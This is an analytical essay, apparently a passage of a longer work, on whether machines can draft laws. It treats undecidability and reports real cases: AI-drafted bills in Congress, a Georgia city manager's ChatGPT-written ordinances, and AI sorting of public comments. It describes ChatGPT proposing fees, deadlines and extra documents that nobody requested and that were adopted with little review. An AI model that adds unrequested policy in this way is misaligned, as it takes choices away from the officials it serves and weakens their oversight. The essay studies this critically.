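In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) objects to these arguments on more technical grounds, finding that Rice's theorem does not in general show that it is impossible to decide whether a machine has traits such as being moral or contained. The theorem clearly does not cover some requirements, such as answering every question within 1,000 steps, which depends on how a program runs as well as on what it answers. An algorithm can check this requirement because a program can read only a limited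 amount of input in 1,000 steps.

### Typical cases and good enough answers

A problem is undecidable or intractable because of its hardest cases, and the regulator's case may be easy. Suppose the bill's 30 clauses fall into six groups of five, and clauses affect one another only within a group. The committee can find the best choice for each group separately. Each group has 32 combinations, so the committee has to score only 192 combinations to find the best of more than a billion packages.

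A good package is much easier to find than the best one, however the clauses interact. If the committee scores 1,000 packages chosen at random, the chance that at least one is among the top 1 per cent is 1 − 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 99.996 per cent. Random sampling would not help much if a handful of packages were far better than all the rest, because the top 1 per cent contains more than ten million packages and the sample would probably miss those few.

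Gumbau Mezquita uses chess, which has about 10<sup>44</sup> positions, as an example of a finite problem that no machine could search completely. Chess programs still beat the best human players, because winning requires better moves than the opponent's, not perfect ones. Similarly, a machine that wrote better eligibility rules than the regulator's staff would be useful even if it never found the best ones.

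This reply is weaker when people look for the hard cases on purpose. Random tests may show that a rule works for 99.9 per cent of applications, but a doctor who wants to get round it will look for the other 0.1 per cent and tell colleagues about it. Approximation is therefore more acceptable when the regulator is choosing a rule than when it is checking whether anyone can exploit it. A proof that covers every case is most valuable for the few requirements that must never fail, such as the ban on treating patients with damaged livers.

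### Whether people escape these limits

If human minds are computable, a human legislature can do no better on any undecidable problem than a machine could. Fox defends the physical Church–Turing thesis, that no physical process can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. Quantum computers may solve some problems much faster, but ordinary computers can simulate them, however slowly. Fox applies the thesis to intelligent machines, but it would also apply to brains, since they are physical. The thesis is a claim about the laws of physics, and nobody can prove it mathematically.

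The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose denied that human minds are computable. Lucas based his 1961 argument on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows how to construct a true sentence that a given formal system cannot prove, provided the system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic. Lucas claimed that a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, so the mathematician's mind cannot be equivalent to that system. He applied the same reasoning to every other such system and concluded that no machine could be equivalent to a human mind. Penrose developed the argument in books from 1989 onwards and suggested that the brain might use physical processes that no computer can simulate.

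The usual objection is that the mathematician knows only that if the system is consistent, the sentence is true, and the system can prove that conditional statement too. To know that the sentence is true, the mathematician would have to know that the system is consistent. That may be easy for a simple system, but a system that captured all of someone's mathematical reasoning would be very complicated, and the person might have no way of knowing whether it contained a contradiction. People also hold inconsistent beliefs, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to an inconsistent system.

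Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, it would not follow that people can solve the halting problem, let alone that legislators can find the best rule. Seeing that Gödel's sentence is true would not help a committee compare a billion packages of clauses, or help a regulator identify which patients have liver damage that their blood tests missed.

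## Machine drafting in legislatures and agencies

The drafting failures known in governments so far involve much more ordinary problems than undecidability. Bills have defined "state" too narrowly, a city has passed an ordinance without a hearing, and an official has proposed terms he could not explain. The model is not always the cause. It may do its own task well, and the rule may still be bad if nobody does the rest of the work.

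### Bills that take longer to fix than to write

In the US House of Representatives, nonpartisan lawyers in the Office of Legislative Counsel turn members' proposals into statutory language. In August 2026, Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* reported, based on interviews with eight current and former officials, that error-ridden AI drafts were straining the office. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, traces the best-known claim, that fixing such drafts takes longer than writing new ones, to one anonymous person who had advised the office on the technology, so it is an informed impression rather than a measurement.

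Congressional staff and outside groups were using the models for wording, and most of the reported mistakes look like wording mistakes. According to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, some drafts cited earlier statutes incorrectly, and others defined "state" as only the 50 states, which would exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations from federal programmes. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, said that AI cannot determine whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant.

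Ballou's example involves aims as well as wording. Suppose a bill is meant to help families pay for a $1,000 wheelchair ramp. A deduction saves $370 for a family whose top tax rate is 37 per cent, but only $120 for one whose top rate is 12 per cent. A credit can save both families the full $1,000, but an ordinary credit does nothing for a family that owes no tax, whereas a grant helps that family too. A model told only to "help families pay for ramps" could write any of these, and each would benefit different people. The problem is that nobody has told the model whom the bill should help most, not that it lacks grounding, since it may represent tax credits perfectly well.

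The House once had a routine for settling such choices. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes the method of Ward Hussey, the main tax drafter for much of the postwar period. Members first discussed a policy in concept. Hussey then questioned their staff about its consequences and the alternatives before writing the text. In the mid-1990s the House's tax committee began to require statutory language before it would consider a proposal. Text could then be written before the policy was settled, and staff were getting the nuances wrong long before they had chatbots.

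Congress also has fewer people to ask Hussey's questions. In testimony to Congress, Noveck (2025) put committee staff at roughly 40 per cent below their 1980 level. The drafting office now has more lawyers, but Stan reports that their average experience has fallen by 22 per cent since the 116th Congress, which ended in early 2021. In the 118th Congress the office prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced. For its present 78 attorneys, that would mean about 390 bills each in two years, plus amendments. Gizmodo's *It's Absolutely Terrifying* reports that requests in 2025 were 72 per cent higher than two years earlier. Nobody has shown how much of the rise is due to AI, but a person requesting a bill can now produce a draft with a model in very little time, and the office's lawyers still have to check it.

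Engadget notes that staff who rely on a model may also learn less about the issue. They would then be unable to answer a drafter's questions, even if the drafter had time to ask them.

Some narrower tools avoid part of the problem. The office's Comparative Print Suite shows how a proposal would change existing law. If it cannot place a change, it returns an error instead of a guess, which makes it useful in the same way as a safety checker that may answer "don't know". *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a tool that generates legislation to comply with a Senate rule that provisions in certain budget bills must affect the budget. A group of House Republicans used it for a plan with $1.6 trillion in cuts. The group had its own aims, and the Senate rule gave the tool a fairly definite requirement to meet.

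A legislator quoted by The Economist (2026) sometimes runs a prompt ten or even a hundred times to find the right answer. This helps with errors that vary from run to run. But if the prompt doesn't specify whom a bill should help, all hundred answers may reflect the same unexamined choice.

### A city manager and his chatbot

Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, which has about 20,000 residents, delegated much more than wording to ChatGPT. The journalist Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to local governments, and Spell supplied his entire ChatGPT history of 1,974 sessions, which Hsieh describes in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). No other government gave Hsieh anything comparable, so it is unclear how typical Kingsland is.

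In December 2025 Spell had heard talk of a data centre, and the city had no building standards for one. He gave ChatGPT some regulations proposed in DeKalb County and told it to rewrite them as an ordinance for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. It wrote and edited most of the document, including the standards for water and noise and the rules for testing generators. Before the council voted, a member praised the work of whoever had put the ordinance together. The council passed it less than three months after the first draft, by three votes to none, with one member absent.

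Downing (2026), in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, writes that the ordinance referred to a zoning district that Kingsland reportedly does not have. Wilkins (2026), in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT*, reports that the city also failed to hold a public hearing required by state law. After the vote, a landowner applied to rezone about 700 acres for a technology park with room for data centres, and residents demanded answers. Spell asked ChatGPT to reword a reply so it would not sound as if the city had broken the law. The council later rescinded the ordinance.

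The missing district is the closest any of these cases comes to a grounding failure. Whether ChatGPT copied the name or invented it, the phrase read like law but matched no district on Kingsland's map. The limit was practical, though, because a model with access to the city's zoning code could have checked the name. A hurried lawyer adapting DeKalb's text could have made the same mistake.

The city of Kingsland was at fault for not holding a hearing, perhaps through carelessness, and a flawless draft would not have fixed that. A hearing is part of the procedure that makes a text binding. It also lets officials learn what residents know and want before they vote, but in Kingsland the objections came afterward.

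In other sessions, the model filled in policy that nobody had asked for. *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l’IA ?* (Guillaud, 2026) recounts one from October 2025 about backflow, or water flowing the wrong way through pipes. ChatGPT drafted rules from a simple instruction and offered to turn them into a formatted ordinance. Spell agreed 40 seconds later. ChatGPT then suggested a resolution setting fees and inspection deadlines, followed by a guide for staff and customers. The session took about three minutes, and the city adopted the regulatory package almost word for word.

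Deciding what residents must pay is a policy choice, and Spell made it, if at all, by saying yes to ChatGPT's suggestions. Downing reports that the city's water superintendent did not recognise one of ChatGPT's water fees and called another a mistake. When Hsieh asked what certain terms in another resolution referred to, Spell said you would have to ask GPT where they came from. The chatbot's design probably contributed, since from April 2025 more than half of its replies to Spell ended by suggesting a specific next step. A rule could therefore grow without anybody deciding that the city needed the additions.

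Spell defends the practice by saying that he and his staff review every ordinance, and that the city uses a text unchanged only when it meets the city's needs. This defence is reasonable for standard documents. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) describes an anti-discrimination policy that passed four days after a single prompt, with only the contact details changed. Many cities need nearly the same policy, and rewriting it just to make it original would gain nothing.

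Review is less reliable when a rule has to fit local conditions or settle something new. In March 2025 Spell asked the model for an ordinance on tiny houses, and this time he supplied aims, such as limiting the effect on existing neighbourhoods. The draft still had a gap that the city's own review missed. Hsieh showed it to an experienced planning official from another county, who noticed that a distance rule did not specify whether to measure from the nearest house or from the property line.

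### Public comments on federal rules

When a US federal agency proposes a regulation, it generally has to invite and consider public comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which excerpts a Bloomberg report by Stephen Lee, describes several agencies that now use or test AI at this stage. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a tool that classifies each commenter as supporting a proposal, opposing it or neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments into categories and detect their sentiment. Agencies that use AI in these ways delegate part of the fact-finding to it. Dooling says some agencies use AI to write regulations, which delegates at least the wording as well.

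Labels of this kind can be accurate and still leave out important information. If the health regulator received 5,000 identical letters in favour of its mobility test and only the watchmaker's letter against it, a tool might count them correctly, but staff who read only the totals would miss his point about hands. The regulator could have the model list every new factual claim, with a link to the letter it came from, and have staff read those letters.

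The legal worry is about reasons. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to use reasoned decision-making, and former officials warn that courts may overturn actions associated with AI. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports a similar concern, that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. The argument seems to be this:

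1. A court will uphold a rule only if the agency can give adequate reasons for it.
2. Nobody can generally trace how a current AI system reached its output.
3. Therefore an agency that relies on such an output cannot give adequate reasons.

The conclusion follows only when the output itself is the reason. Courts examine the agency's stated reasons and the evidence behind them, not what happened in an official's brain. If a model suggests a cut-off score of 60 and staff then confirm from the trial data that patients above 60 benefit most, the agency has a reason, regardless of how the model arrived at the number.

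But if the agency defends a rule by saying that most comments supported it, and only the tool has read them, the agency must show that the tool sorts comments reliably. It could have staff label a random sample of 400 comments. If they disagreed with the tool on 20, its error rate would be about 5 per cent, give or take two percentage points. A court could assess this evidence without anyone understanding how the tool works internally.

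A subtler danger is that a model can also write the justification for a rule. An official might adopt a rule for one reason, or for none, and then ask the model for a persuasive explanation. That explanation might satisfy a court even though nobody at the agency had reasoned that way. Lawyers can do the same for their clients, but a model makes it much cheaper.

### California's proposed amendment

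Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, wants to amend the state's constitution to prevent AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reports that she planned to introduce the amendment on 7 December 2026. It needs two-thirds majorities in both houses and then voter approval. Lawmakers could still use AI for research and analysis, and the amendment would not ban AI drafting outright. But a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human decisions in making it.

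Krell did not explain how anyone would establish this. Suppose California's legislature passed a water bill the way Kingsland passed its backflow rules. People asked for the bill and voted for it, but nobody chose the fees. If the vote counts as the human decision, the amendment would almost never apply. If every provision needs its own human decision, a court might have to strike down a law because nobody had thought about one deadline. Law professor Ryan Calo told NPR that legislation against AI use has to be precise about what it forbids and to whom.

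Evidence would also be a problem. Hsieh learned about Kingsland's fees because Spell kept his chat history and handed it over. A rule that voids laws based on such records gives legislators a reason not to keep them. It could also harm people who had relied on a law for years before somebody found the transcript. A duty to disclose AI use before the vote would be easier to enforce, and members could then question the sponsor while the text could still be changed.

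Krell's concern about values is sound, because a draft can serve an aim that nobody chose. Her proposal is harder to defend under the parity test. NPR points out that outside interest groups often write bills that legislators adopt with few changes, and the amendment would not affect those bills. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese thinks AI could even reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking, though he also worries that legislators will stop thinking problems through.

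People may object to officials using AI even when a person makes the final decision. In October, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, cited Google's Gemini to support letting the heads of investigative agencies attend cabinet meetings. The opposition criticised him, although he had used Gemini at most to find an argument.

### The United Arab Emirates' plan

The United Arab Emirates has proposed delegating more to AI than any of these bodies has. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office and a system to connect federal and local laws with court rulings, administrative procedures and public services. Under the plan, AI would track the effects of laws and suggest amendments. The government expected lawmaking to become up to 70 per cent faster.

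The plan covers fact-finding, derivation, wording and preparing revisions, and leaves enactment to the existing authorities. Its most promising feature is the link to courts and services, which could supply feedback that a model trained only on statutes would lack. However, the forecast of 70 per cent concerned speed, and amendments produced quickly can still be bad. Whether the system improves the law will depend on which effects it records and who can object when the records miss something.

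### Three ways to divide the work

Proposals for using machines in rule-making differ in which of the five tasks they leave to people:

| Task | Machine-readable rules beside the text | Agent that administers a constitution | Machine drafts with human ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | People, with help from software | Mostly the agent, case by case | Mostly the machine |
| Choosing aims | People | People, in the constitution | People, but the machine where instructions run out |
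| Deriving the rule | People | People, with the agent filling gaps | The machine |
| Wording the rule | People, who also approve a coded version | People | The machine |
| Enacting and revising | People | People, with the agent carrying out their decisions | People vote on the machine's text |

*Computing can help fix red tape*, thirdorder's summary of an article written with Vinay Chaudri, makes the most cautious proposal of the three. Governments would publish structured data and machine-readable rules alongside the legal text. Software could then help people comply, and could search a large body of regulations for conflicts. People would still decide what the rules should be, because computer analysis alone cannot make those decisions legitimate.

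The best argument for the proposal is that writing the coded version exposes gaps in a rule before it binds anyone. Suppose the medicine rule requires "a liver test every month". A patient who has tests on 1 July and 31 August has had one in each calendar month, but the tests are 61 days apart. A programmer cannot code the rule without asking the regulator whether it meant calendar months or intervals of 30 days.

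The main objection is that the coded version may become the rule in practice. If every clinic's software counts 30 days, it makes little difference to a patient that the official text means something else. Hildebrandt's worry about replacing "reasonable" with a distance in kilometres applies here too. The regulator could state that the text prevails and let doctors override the software, but this would help patients only if they knew the two versions differed. It may be better to leave phrases such as "no reasonable alternative" uncoded and have the software refer those cases to a person.

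In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider reluctantly suggests that each online community write a constitution in ordinary language and let an AI agent administer it. Schneider once thought that communities needed software with fixed rules to protect them from the people who run the servers, who tend to accumulate power. Such software is predictable, but it takes expertise to set up, and clever members find ways to break the spirit of a rule while obeying its letter.

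An online group for people with a muscle disease might have a constitution that forbids medical advice that endangers members and explains that the group values frank talk about living with treatment. If a member posted that he had skipped a liver test because he was too tired to travel, a keyword filter might delete the post, but an AI agent could recognise that he was describing his own experience and not advising anyone. Members could change the policy without a programmer by voting to amend the constitution, and the agent would follow the new text.

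The members choose the aims and write the main rules, but the agent decides cases the rules leave unclear. The main objection is to this role. AI agents vary in their answers and carry biases from their training, as Schneider acknowledges, and a new version of the model could change the group's rules in practice without a vote. Schneider suggests that a supermajority could be allowed to overrule the agent. This safeguard has to work without the agent's cooperation, and its threshold matters. If only 40 members of a group of 100 ever vote, they can't meet a threshold of two-thirds of all members, but 27 votes would be enough if the threshold were two-thirds of the votes cast.

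Members of a chat group can usually escape a mistake easily by leaving and starting another group. Patients cannot leave the only scheme that supplies their medicine, so if an agent ran that scheme under the same arrangement, they would need a way to appeal to people who can reverse its decisions.

### When ratification becomes a formality

In the fullest form of delegation, a machine would investigate a problem and draft a rule, and elected representatives would vote on it. The case for this is strong in some respects. A vote gives a text legal force whoever wrote it, and legislators already pass bills written by their staff or lobbyists. In laboratory experiments, players have preferred some machine-designed rules to those designed by people. The legislature would also still make the final decision, as long as it could reject the draft.

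Kingsland's council had the same power. The objection is that such a power may do very little. The AI Governance Institute notes that nobody told the council about ChatGPT's role before its votes. In Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, the lawyer Kay Firth-Butterfield objects that societies are letting AI create laws without having agreed that it should, and that the public cannot question how officials used the tools. Wilkins reports that a member of Congress who used Claude to write language for a defence bill accidentally pasted the chatbot's advice into the public record. Careful reading would probably have caught the mistake.

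Better models may make human review less careful. Suppose a thorough review takes eight hours and one draft in 50 contains a serious error. Reviewers then spend an average of 400 hours for each serious error they might catch. If a new model makes a serious error in only one draft in 500, that rises to 4,000 hours, and a busy council will be tempted to skim. The council may accept the risk of missing a faulty citation. But reviewers who skim will also miss a draft that serves the wrong aim, and a draft can do that without containing any errors.

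A vote on a single draft gives a lot of power to whoever prepares it. Suppose a regulator's board would score having no rule at 40 out of 100. If the machine presents a draft worth 45, the board should accept it, even though another possible draft would be worth 80. The board does make a real decision, but only between that draft and no rule. It would have more control if it asked for several drafts built on different aims.

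Voters could also require officials to show that they understand what they ratify. Before a vote, the sponsor of an ordinance might have to explain, without consulting the model, where each fee and deadline came from. Spell could not have done this for the terms that Hsieh asked about. This requirement would slow drafting, but it would reveal which terms no person had chosen. It would also give officials a reason to keep the skills that Calo fears they will lose.

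One way to test how carefully a council reviews drafts is to plant known errors in some of them, see whether the reviewers find them, and remove any they miss before the vote. This is a better measure than the number of drafts the council rejects, since a low number may only mean that the drafts are good. If reviewers found only six of ten planted errors, they would probably be missing a good share of real errors of the same kind. The test would work for errors such as a wrong fee or a zoning district that does not exist, but less well for a draft's aims, because the people planting the errors would first have to agree on which aims are wrong.
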